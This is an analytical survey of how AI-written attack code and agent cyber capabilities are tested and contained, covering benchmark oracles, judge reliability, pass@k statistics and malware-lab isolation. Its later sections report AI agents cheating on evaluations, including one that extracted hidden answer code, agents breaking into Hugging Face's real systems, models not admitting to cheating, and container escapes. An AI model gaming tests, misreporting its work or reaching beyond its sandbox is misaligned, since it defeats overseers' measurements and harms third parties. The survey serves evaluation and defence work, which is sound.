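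ACCA accepts a generated snippet immediately if its text is identical to the reference. Otherwise, it adds a beginning and an end to make the snippet a complete program, then checks the syntax. A correct snippet can fail this check because it refers to a label elsewhere in the program, so ACCA adds a dummy label and tries again. It rejects snippets with any other kind of error.

For the remaining pieces, ACCA uses symbolic execution, which simulates a program with symbols in place of actual numbers. Suppose one program adds 1 to a number x and doubles the result, while another doubles x and adds 2. The first ends with 2(x + 1) and the second with 2x + 2. These are equal for every x, so one comparison covers all the inputs, while a unit test could only sample them. When a program can branch, ACCA follows every path. It then compares the final values in the registers and on the stack (a temporary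 storage area), the flags that record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and the conditions that led to each path. The two programs count as equivalent only if all their end states match. If a program runs for more than 100 steps, ACCA stops it and records a failure.

Cotroneo and colleagues tested ACCA on 590 descriptions from an enlarged assembly collection. Five models, including ChatGPT, each wrote code for every description, and three people with experience in assembly and security also judged all 2,950 pieces. ACCA's verdict matched the human raters' on about 93% of the pieces. Its correlation with their scores averaged 0.84, compared with 0.69 for edit distance and 0.59 for exact match. In the 2022 study, exact match had been the better of those two text metrics on assembly, so the best text metric on one collection may not be the best on another.

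The human reference also has a weakness. The raters worked independently, then attributed their disagreements to oversight and corrected them until they agreed on every piece. The 93% therefore measures agreement with their consensus, and it is unclear how closely one rater working alone would have matched that consensus.

Cotroneo and colleagues report that about 99% of the disagreements were false failures, or all but about two of roughly 200 (calculated from the rounded percentages). As a result, the models' average success rate was 65% according to ACCA and 71% according to the human raters. In one case, the code had to put a zero on the stack. The reference set one register to zero and copied it to the stack, and the model did the same with a different register. Both versions did what was required, but they left different values in the registers, so ACCA rejected the model's version.

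Some of these rejections are arguably fair. A program that overwrites a register may destroy a value that a later step needs, and a person reading one short piece can easily miss this. Two common ways to add 1 to a register also affect the processor's flags differently, so ACCA would not treat them as equivalent, though the human raters could.

The rare false passes occurred because ACCA judged a piece of code apart from the rest of its program. In one case, the model left out a label, a name that marks a place in the code. This didn't affect the piece itself, but an instruction elsewhere that needed the label would fail. In another, the description specified a jump only if a counter was not zero, but the model wrote one that always jumps. ACCA accepted this because both versions reached the same end state.

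ACCA takes less than half a second on average to assess a piece of code, while a human rater took about 20 seconds. But it works only on assembly, its results are only as good as the reference, and the longest pieces in the collection had 18 instructions. Cotroneo and colleagues also state that it doesn't assess security. A piece can match its reference perfectly and still be useless against a particular computer.

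They also tried having a language model score the code. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, each description with the generated code and asked for a 1 or a 0. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with the human scores, below the 0.43 of a simple compile check. When they gave it the reference program instead of the description, the correlation rose to 0.64.

ChatGPT's overall pass rate could be accurate even when its judgments of individual samples were poor. When it judged CodeBERT's code from the descriptions, its pass rate was within 2 percentage points of the human figure, while ACCA's was 10 points off. Yet ACCA was far better at identifying which samples were correct, with a correlation of 0.78 compared with ChatGPT's 0.42. When ChatGPT judged its own code from the descriptions, its pass rate was 24 points off and the correlation was 0.07. More recent models are probably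 better judges, but testers should still check a judge on individual samples as well as on the average.

### Counting answers instead of working code

In December 2023, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta published *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, which tested whether models would help with a cyberattack. The same encryption script can protect a person's files or hold them to ransom, so the researchers tested how models responded to requests that stated a harmful purpose, without running the code.

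CyberSecEval has 1,000 such requests, 100 for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The model under test answers each request three times. A program first searches each reply for typical refusal phrases. If it finds none, one language model describes what the reply would mean for an attack, and another classifies the reply as helpful or unhelpful to an attacker. The score is the share of all replies classified as helpful. Across seven models from Meta and OpenAI, the average was 52% or 53% (the paper gives both figures).

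Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 of the automated judge's verdicts by hand. The judge was right 94% of the time when it called a reply helpful (precision), and it found 84% of the helpful replies (recall), so it undercounted them overall. If the same error rates hold for the whole benchmark, a measured rate of 53% corresponds to a true rate of about 59% (calculated). Young and Moody found that the paper reports no measure of agreement between raters, so the reliability of the human verdicts is also uncertain.

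If a reader takes the score as a measure of working code, a program that looks useful but crashes is a false pass, which can happen because neither the judge nor the people who checked the judge had to run any code. A reply that opens with an apology and then gives a working program might be a false failure, because the search for refusal phrases comes first.

The score also mixes willingness with ability. A reply counts only if it contributes significantly to the request, so a model that tries to help but writes nonsense gets the same result as one that declines. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that Meta's programming model, Code Llama, complied more often than its general model, Llama 2. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that Code Llama may be better able to answer, or may have had less safety training, but the score doesn't show which explanation is right. The judge models also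 came from the same two families as the models they judged, so they may have shared some blind spots.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single requests, with no chance for the model to improve its code, and did not check whether the replies could be combined into a complete attack. The other half of their benchmark tests whether models accidentally write insecure code. It uses BLEU to judge the quality of the code, although Chen and colleagues had shown two years earlier that BLEU does this poorly.

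### Refusals and correct answers in the same test

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RedCode*, measured refusal and apparent correctness separately. One half of their benchmark, RedCode-Gen, has 160 requests for malicious functions, 20 in each of eight categories. The requests use HumanEval's format but come without unit tests. Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid the complexity of writing such tests for open-ended software like malware. (Hortea and colleagues did use unit tests in 2026, for single functions.)

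RedCode-Gen uses GPT-4 to grade each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (complete and sufficient code), and a compiler to check whether the code runs. Guo and colleagues also submitted the code to VirusTotal, a service that reports whether any of a range of antivirus products flags a file as malicious. The results for five of the nine models show how much compliance and correctness can differ.

| Model | Answered | Judged correct | Judged correct among those answered | Flagged by antivirus |
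|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder | 88.7% | 49.4% | 56% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 69.4% | 86% | 3.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 60.0% | 40.0% | 67% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 38.1% | 16.9% | 44% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |

(The "answered" column is 100% minus the refusal rate that Guo and colleagues report, and the fourth column divides the third by the second.)

DeepSeekCoder answered the most requests and would rank first by compliance rate, but GPT-4o would rank first by correctness because the judge accepted far more of its answers. GPT-3.5 answered one request in eight, and the judge accepted none of those answers. Its refusals reduced its score, but its few answers provide no evidence that it could do the tasks.

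A "judged correct" result still depends mostly on GPT-4's assessment of the code. GPT-4 can falsely pass a program that appears to include everything in the description but does not work, or falsely fail a working program that looks incomplete because its structure is unusual.

Another experiment suggests that false passes may matter. Guo and colleagues turned the same models into agents that could see the judge's score and comments and revise their code. DeepSeekCoder's judged accuracy rose from 49.4% to 79.4%. Fewer refusals explain at most 10 percentage points of that rise, and the share of its programs that antivirus products flagged stayed at 4.4%. The revised programs may have been better, but the agent was also learning what raised the judge's score. A separate judge, or tests that the agent could not see, would have made the result more convincing. The agent's attempts were also not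 independent, so the result can't be compared with an ordinary pass@1.

The antivirus results are hard to interpret as a measure of working code, because the test can pass a harmless program that resembles known malware and fail a working program that no product recognises. Guo and colleagues take the low detection rates to mean that model-written malware is still much less malicious than malware written by people. That conclusion holds only if the same products would flag human-written code much more often when it is submitted in the same form.

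RedCode also reports a correlation of 0.448 between RedCode-Gen accuracy and HumanEval pass@1, and interprets it as a link between ordinary programming skill and the quality of malicious code. The link is plausible, but nine models are too few to establish it. Two unrelated sets of nine scores would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, more than a fifth of the time (calculated). Refusals also lower the RedCode-Gen accuracy of some models that program well, such as Claude Opus, which refused nearly every request.

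### Inspecting the machine after the run

RedCode-Exec, the other half of Guo and colleagues' benchmark, tests what an agent does to a computer. Each test runs in a Docker container, a separate environment with its own files and programs. The researchers add whatever the task needs, such as files, websites or running programs. When the agent has finished, a script examines the result.

If the task is to delete a file, the script lists the folder's contents and checks whether the file is still there. If the task is to read a file, it searches the output for a word that the file contains. The script then records a rejection, an execution failure or an attack success, which separates refusals from failed attempts.

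Guo and colleagues also tested the scripts by running each risky program directly, without an agent, and editing the program until it worked and the script detected the unsafe result. This reduces false failures, because every script has detected at least one real success. False failures are still possible if an agent carries out the task in a way the script doesn't check for, such as moving a file to another folder instead of deleting it. The testing does less to prevent false passes. For example, a word used as evidence that a file has been read could also appear in an error message.

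The benchmark contains 4,050 tests covering 25 kinds of risk in Python and Bash. Each test presents its task as finished code, a short summary or a detailed description. The agent has to write the code itself only when it receives a summary or description. When it receives finished code, a success shows that it was willing to run the code and could use its tools, but doesn't show that it can write an attack.

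Some of the risks are also much less serious than the term "attack success" suggests. One is an ordinary program that doesn't handle unexpected input. Agents rejected such programs less often than commands that could damage the operating system or its files. This may be reasonable, since running a faulty program in a test environment often does no harm. A high average success rate across all 25 risks therefore doesn't show that agents readily carry out serious attacks.

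In one half of RedCode, agents based on the strongest models, such as GPT-4, were more likely to refuse to run risky code. In the other half, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write malicious functions. It refused only 13.8% of the requests, and the judge rated 65% of the results correct. The first result alone could make the model seem relatively safe.

### The case for dynamic tests

Most earlier security benchmarks relied on fixed rules that search code for suspicious patterns, or on a language model's opinion. *SeCodePLT* (2024) argues that both are less precise than dynamic testing, which means running the program and observing what it does. It describes a model judge as the weaker of the two, because the verdict depends on the judge's ability and the wording of its instructions. The correlations that Cotroneo and colleagues found for ChatGPT support that concern, at least for an older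 judge.

The benchmark mainly tests whether models write secure code and can find or repair flaws. It has more than 5,900 samples in Python, C, C++ and Java, covering 44 types of weakness. Its method of checking its tests is also useful for offensive code. Each sample pairs a flawed program with a repaired version. Both versions must pass the functionality tests, but only the repaired one may pass the security tests. The researchers discard any sample that doesn't meet both conditions. The tests therefore have to accept a known good program and reject a known bad one, whereas RedCode's check used only programs that should succeed.

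Even these tests can be unfair to a model. In one of the benchmark's examples, a function checks the size of a photograph before another function decompresses it. The decompression works only if the width is even, but nobody could tell this from the first function alone. A model that saw only that function could write a sensible check and still fail, so the researchers also give the model the related functions.

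A program can falsely pass the security tests if it handles the tested inputs safely but has a different flaw. For some C and C++ programs, the researchers create ordinary test inputs by fuzzing, which means trying many automatically altered inputs, and keep those that don't crash the repaired program. If such a test checks only for a crash, a program that gives the wrong answer without crashing will also pass.

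An appendix to *SeCodePLT* applies the same principle to attacks. Earlier benchmarks often tested a model's knowledge of attacks by asking it questions. The appendix describes a simulated network in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, so the tester can judge the attack by its effect on the machines. This makes the whole environment part of the test oracle, and faults in it could produce the wrong result. A weak attack could succeed because a machine was misconfigured, or a strong one could fail because a server had crashed beforehand.

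## Repeated attempts in tests of AI agents, 2024 to 2026

An agent that attacks a simulated network rarely succeeds with the first program it writes, so testers score the whole attempt. An attempt counts as a success if it reaches its goal, even if most of the code the agent wrote failed.

### From one program to one attempt

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) published an early example, *Cybench*, with 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams race to find hidden flags. In each of up to 15 rounds, the model wrote a command, and the harness ran it and showed the model the output. An attempt passed if the agent submitted the correct flag or if the flag appeared in a command's output. A wrong answer ended the attempt.

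An agent that completes most of a task still scores zero under this rule, so Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the weakness. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly. It named the wrong file but gave the correct flag, so the run counted as a full pass on the task.

The questions also served as hints. GPT-4o found 12.5% of the flags without them and 17.5% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with them. But each question allowed up to five rounds, so a task with five questions allowed 25 rounds instead of 15. GPT-4o's gain could have come from the hints, the extra rounds or chance.

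With one attempt per task and no hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven of the 40 tasks and GPT-4o solved five. When Zhang and colleagues took the best of three attempts, both models solved seven. With a single attempt and no hints, no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

### What counts as a successful exploit

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 flaws that developers had already found and repaired in 188 software projects. The agent receives the flawed code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. Unlike a puzzle, real software has no planted flag for the agent to find, so the harness runs the input on the versions from before and after the repair. Both contain sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. The attempt passes if the old version crashes and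 the repaired version does not, which ties the crash to the described flaw.

Under this rule, all 759 of the ag
ents' inputs that crashed the repaired version counted as failures. But 35 of them also crashed the newest version of the software and led Wang and colleagues to nine previously unreported flaws.

Crashing a program is usually only the start of an attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an input that triggers a known flaw and asked them to turn it into a working exploit, one that lets the attacker run code without permission. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript, and the core of the Linux operating system. For each target, the test software generates a secret string, called a flag, and puts it where only a working exploit can reach it.

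To pass a task on ExploitGym, an agent must capture the flag using the flaw in the task, which a second agent checks by reading the record of the attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but passed 157 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 but passed 120. In the other cases, the agents had usually found a more useful flaw nearby. Requiring the specified flaw widened the gap between the two models from 16 tasks to 37. The number of passes is more relevant to a defender who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is, while the number of flags is more relevant to an attacker, who can use any flaw that works.

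Two of the researchers checked the judges' verdicts on 58 attempts. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them on all 58. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56 and wrongly passed the other two, each of which exploited an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's attempts, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high. At the same error rate, about five of the 157 would be false passes (calculated), which is too few to change the order of the two models.

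Nobody knows how many of the 898 tasks are possible, because some of the flaws may not be exploitable. Mythos Preview's success rate of 17.5% (calculated) is a share of all 898, so a score of 100% may be impossible for any agent.

These results also come from programs with their standard defences off. Wang and colleagues turned the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Some of that fall was probably due to chance, because an agent that solves a task once can fail it the second time under the same conditions. Repeating the tasks with the defences still off would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

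The developers' filters were also off, and GPT-5.5 scored 120 with them off. When Wang and colleagues ran it on the same tasks with OpenAI's default filters, it scored zero. The filters blocked 88.2% of the attempts before the agent's first action, and the remaining attempts made no progress towards an exploit.

Newer benchmarks cover more steps in one attempt. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair the code. It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects.

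### How many attempts a score includes

Developers publish scores like these in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Wang and colleagues report that cards for the Claude, Kimi and GLM models use CyberGym. In their own results, they give each model one attempt per task. A card that counted the best of several attempts would report a higher score for the same model, so a reader has to check k before comparing two cards.

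The number of attempts per task can differ from the k in pass@k. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the model made five attempts at each security puzzle. It succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert level, which is a pass@1 score.

| Test | Attempts per task | Limit on each attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 2024 | 1 | 15 rounds | GPT-4o, 12.5% |
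| Cybench, 2024 | Best of 3 | 15 rounds | GPT-4o, 17.5% |
| CyberGym, 2025 | 1 | 100 rounds | Claude Sonnet 4, 17.9% |
| ExploitGym, 2026 | 1 | 2 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, 17.5% |
| AISI expert puzzles, 2026 | Average of 5 | 50 million tokens | Claude Mythos Preview, 73% |

The results in the table come from different tasks, so they do not show progress from one row to the next.

Some papers also report how many tasks at least one of several agents solved. On CyberGym, four agent programs that all ran GPT-4.1 together solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly double the best program's score. On ExploitGym, all the runs together solved 239 tasks. These totals differ from pass@k because each agent has its own chance of success. To learn whether variety helped, a tester would have to compare four different agents with four attempts by the best one.

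### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

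In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 (calculated). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had finished in 6 of 10. The two results give very different pass@1 scores, 30% and 60% (calculated).

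| Measure | 3 of 10 finished | 6 of 10 finished |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 60% |
| pass@3 | 71% | 97% |
| pass@10 | 100% | 100% |
| pass^3 | 0.8% | 17% |

A headline that a model "solved" the range is in effect a pass@10 score, which would be the same for both versions. Both would be weak results for someone who needs the attack to work three times in a row.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. By the Clopper–Pearson method, 3 of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 of 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. If both versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, chance would split the successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time (calculated with Fisher's exact test, which compares small samples). These results alone therefore do not establish that the newer version is better. A tester would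 need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% (calculated).

A second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an attack on an industrial control system, gives some further support for an improvement. The earlier version never completed it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier version also had ten attempts, chance would produce a gap that large about 21% of the time (calculated). The newer version did better on both ranges, so it is probably better, but the evidence is weaker than a doubling of the success rate suggests.

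Results reported under one model name can also come from different versions of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes part of a public disagreement about Mythos Preview to this. Some benchmark results came from an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while AISI and others had tested a stronger version from April.

The average number of steps completed gives more information than a count of finished attempts, because it distinguishes an attempt that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 5. In a chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, both models average about 22 steps. The average is still an imperfect measure, because the steps are not equally hard and many attempts can stall at the same one.

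In July, AISI ran two more models on The Last Ones, ten times each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI notes that a stalled attempt doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

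By then the strongest models were becoming too capable for such tests to measure fully. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra later took over AISI's harder range, Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score, the test can't show how much better it is than GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

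### Attempts, tokens and feedback

Ten attempts with 10 million tokens each use the same total as one attempt with 100 million, but they help with different problems. A new attempt lets the agent start over after an early mistake, while a larger budget lets it finish a task that needs many tokens even when nothing goes wrong. If a task needs at least 20 million tokens, every attempt limited to 10 million will fail.

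In March 2026, AISI and Irregular measured the effect of larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a low limit can hide progress from one model to the next.

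AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The same 50 million tokens would allow 25 short attempts. If the model has a 5% chance on each attempt at every task, at least one of the 25 will succeed 72% of the time (calculated), so short attempts are the better choice. If it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, the 25 attempts still give 5%, and the long attempt is much better.

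Wang and colleagues extended the ExploitGym time limit from two hours to six for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped gaining after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. METR (2026), a research non-profit, argues in a July note that a plain score is enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but that a metric has to include spending when it raises the score substantially. By that standard, a single number describes Opus 4.6 fairly well, but Mythos Preview's results should be reported as a curve of successes over time.

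AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time, because without this limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a trend. AISI acknowledges that the resulting scores understate what the models can do. The same model can therefore have quite different scores in two AISI publications, one designed to compare models and the other to find the most they can do.

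An agent can also use feedback within a single attempt. On CyberGym, it can run its input, see whether the program crashed, change the input and run it again. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1's first input did not trigger the flaw, but a slightly altered one did. CyberGym counts the two inputs together as one successful attempt.

Harnesses also differ in whether an agent can try again after learning that its answer was wrong. The original Cybench ended an attempt after one wrong flag, whereas the version that Kassianik and colleagues ran in 2026 allowed three submissions. An agent can use the information that an answer was wrong, so three submissions within one attempt are not three independent attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, combined larger token budgets with repeated submissions and condensed the agent's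 earlier work so that it could continue for longer. They argue that a low score under one tight budget may reflect the test set-up more than the model's ability.

*Humans don't just sample* describes a different difficulty with pass@k. According to the essay, an agent usually stops once it has solved a task, so it is unnatural to keep sampling after a success. A tester can still restart the agent to estimate its success rate, but a user would normally want to know how much one success costs.

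Irregular uses the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Unlike pass@k, it includes the cost of failed attempts. The cost per success is high with a very small budget, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A 100-million-token run on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, three successes in ten runs would cost about $283 each (calculated).

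### When an agent cheats

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

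METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can change a score. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The suite has more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

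| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest (calculated), although both are based on the same model and attempts. The longest tasks have the most influence on where success falls to 50%. If cheating on those tasks counts as success, the model appears to pass nearly everything, and the estimate far exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, so the interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

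Counting an attempt in which the model cheated as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be unfair if it didn't need the shortcut. Leaving the attempt out assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it can solve as on tasks it can't. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR's usual rule is the most sensible for a test of software skill, but METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

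Cheating is harder to distinguish from ability in tests of offensive code. An agent that breaks into the test software to read the answer has failed the task but has also successfully attacked a computer system. A single pass rate can't show both results, so testers need to record them separately, as Wang and colleagues did with flags and successes on ExploitGym.

Evaluators have to read records of what the agent did to find these cases. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that their written reasoning often did not mention it. The records can also reveal failures that have little to do with skill. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 records and found refusals and faulty tool use.

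## Building the isolated laboratory, 2005 to 2026

Malware researchers had to run untrusted code long before language models could write it. Reading a malicious program often does not reveal everything it does, particularly if it takes instructions from a remote server, so researchers run it and record its behaviour. They developed most of the methods that AI testers now use to contain generated code, and they found that containment can change an experiment's result.

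### Containment against realism

In the early 2000s, researchers collected much of their malware with honeypots, which are closely monitored computers that their owners often leave open to attack. *Scalability, Fidelity, and Containment in the Potemkin Virtual Honeyfarm* (Vrable, Ma and colleagues, 2005) described a system that imitated more than 64,000 honeypots on a handful of physical servers. An infected honeypot may attack other people's computers, and its owner could be liable for the damage. Blocking all outgoing traffic is the safest rule, but it prevents the honeypot from completing the exchange of messages that opens an ordinary internet connection, so most attacks never get started. A looser rule allows replies to incoming traffic but still cuts malware off from the servers that send it updates and commands.

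This conflict became harder to manage with botnets, networks of infected computers controlled through a common server. In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe a laboratory they developed and ran for six years. A botnet program in full isolation receives no instructions and does very little. With free access to the internet, it may send spam or help to flood a website with traffic. GQ let the program communicate with its controller and kept its other traffic inside the laboratory. In one activity report, a spam program called Grum made 682 permitted connections to its controller, while the laboratory diverted 144,997 attempts to send mail, so fewer than one in 200 of these connections left the laboratory (calculated).

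Waledac, another spam program, stopped working when the laboratory's substitute mail server did not send the greeting a Google server would have sent. The researchers then let it send one test message to a real Google server. Google recognised the program by how it identified itself, and a public blocklist soon included the laboratory's addresses. After that, the researchers stopped allowing even harmless-looking test messages. They later changed the substitute server to fetch the real server's greeting and pass it on to Waledac.

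Researchers at another laboratory, Botlab, stopped analysing new programs because they concluded that even a harmless-looking message to a controller could cause infected computers elsewhere to send harmful traffic. Kreibich and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that malware may not work properly under tight containment, but say they can guarantee it won't harm others. That guarantee seems too strong, because they assumed that malware could not break out of a virtual machine and had no tool to verify that their containment rules worked as intended.

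*Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. Of the 28 papers for which containment was relevant, 20 (71%) did not mention it, six reported using it, and two reported deliberately using none (counts calculated from the percentages). Elsewhere, the survey gives the share of papers that did not describe their containment rules as 75% or 77%. Papers from the leading conferences did little better, with seven of 11 not mentioning containment.

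A laboratory may have had containment even if the paper did not describe it. Some papers referred to technical reports for details of their set-up, but Rossow and colleagues found that few of those reports explained the containment rules either. Malware could reach the internet in three-quarters of the 36 papers. Without the missing information, readers cannot judge the danger to other people or tell whether the containment affected the results.

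### What a laboratory has to protect

A laboratory that tests generated code has six things to protect. Malware researchers were already familiar with five of them. The sixth, the test answers, is a newer concern because malware laboratories did not usually grade the programs they ran.

| What to protect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The host, the machine that runs the tests | A program deletes files, fills the disk or stays active after its test ends |
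| The laboratory's network | A program reaches other servers or the software that controls the tests |
| Outside parties | A program sends spam or attacks a stranger's computer |
| The next sample's result | A leftover file makes a correct program fail or a wrong one pass |
| The test answers | An agent reads the hidden tests or the expected output |
| Stored malware | Someone opens a sample by mistake or takes a copy |

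The protection needed depends on the task. *Sandboxing Agent Code* (2026), a course guide, advises testers to identify the threat before choosing a tool. A program that reformats a table needs less isolation than one that installs software or can reach passwords and an internal network. The word "isolated" doesn't help much in choosing a tool because, as *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) points out, people use it for several technologies that have different boundaries and fail in different ways.

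### Layers around the code

The lightest form of isolation is a separate process with a time limit, which Hortea and colleagues used for their very small models. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so a crash in the generated program doesn't have to crash the harness. The time limit lets the harness stop a program that loops forever. But the program normally has the same permissions as the person who started it, so it can read or delete that person's files and use the internet.

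A container gives the program its own view of the files, processes and network. If the program deletes every file it can see, it may destroy only a copy that the tester made for that run. However, containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel could expose the host, and so could giving a container more privileges than it needs. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. In 2026 tests, including AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, agents were able to exploit known container misconfigurations.

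A user-space kernel adds a barrier between the container and the host's kernel. Programs use requests called system calls to have the kernel open files, start processes and perform other tasks. gVisor, a widely used user-space kernel, handles these calls in a separate program that works like a kernel, so untrusted code has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. This protects the host from many kernel flaws, though gVisor may have its own. gVisor also slows some programs, and a correct program can fail if it needs a system call that gVisor doesn't support.

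A virtual machine isolates a program more strongly than a container does because it has its own kernel and simulated hardware. A program that takes over the virtual machine still has to get past the software that separates it from the host. A University of Cambridge guide describes a small virtual machine in which a coding agent can use its own project's files but cannot see the host's processes or other files, or any passwords that the user hasn't passed in. Virtual machines take longer to start and cost more to run than containers. They are also less reliable against a capable agent than against ordinary malware, because an agent can search for new flaws during the test.

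None of these layers makes an open internet connection safe. A program inside a perfectly secure virtual machine can still send spam if the network allows it. A physically separate network removes that danger because it has no cable or wireless link to the outside, even for a program that controls every machine in the laboratory. The separation doesn't protect the machines inside, and a person can still carry an infected file out on a memory stick.

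It also makes some tests difficult to run. A tester who uses a commercial model over the internet can collect single programs on one computer and carry them to the separate network. But an agent needs the output of one command before it can write the next, so the tester needs either a model that can run inside the laboratory or a narrow, controlled link to the outside model. Malware researchers have had similar trouble with full isolation. Kreibich and colleagues describe several earlier laboratories with no internet connection, all of which needed substantial effort to imitate the outside world well enough.

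### Network rules, clean machines and records

Laboratories that need some connection usually start with default-deny networking, which blocks all traffic except what the rules allow. At GQ, researchers first ran a new sample with all outgoing traffic diverted to a sink server, which accepts any message but gives no meaningful answer. They studied these messages to separate requests for instructions from attacks. They then allowed only the traffic they believed was safe, using the narrowest rules possible. For example, they might permit only web requests whose addresses followed a particular pattern, since the same program could also use web requests to attack. They reran the sample and adjusted the rules until only the link to the controller was open.

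A gateway between the laboratory and the internet enforced the rules. It could allow, slow or block a connection, redirect it to a different destination or the sink server, or have its contents changed. A separate containment server made these decisions, so researchers could change the rules for one experiment without rebuilding the gateway. Each infected machine had its own virtual network and could communicate with its neighbours only if the rules allowed it. A safety filter also limited the rate of connections.

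Default-deny rules also catch behaviour that researchers did not expect. In 2008, Kreibich and colleagues believed they understood the Storm botnet well. Articles at the time often stated that the computers relaying its messages did not carry out attacks themselves. The laboratory still diverted all traffic except the controller's to a sink server, which began to receive login attempts meant for real file servers. Someone was using the relay computers to add malicious code to web pages. Rules based on the published descriptions would have let these attacks through.

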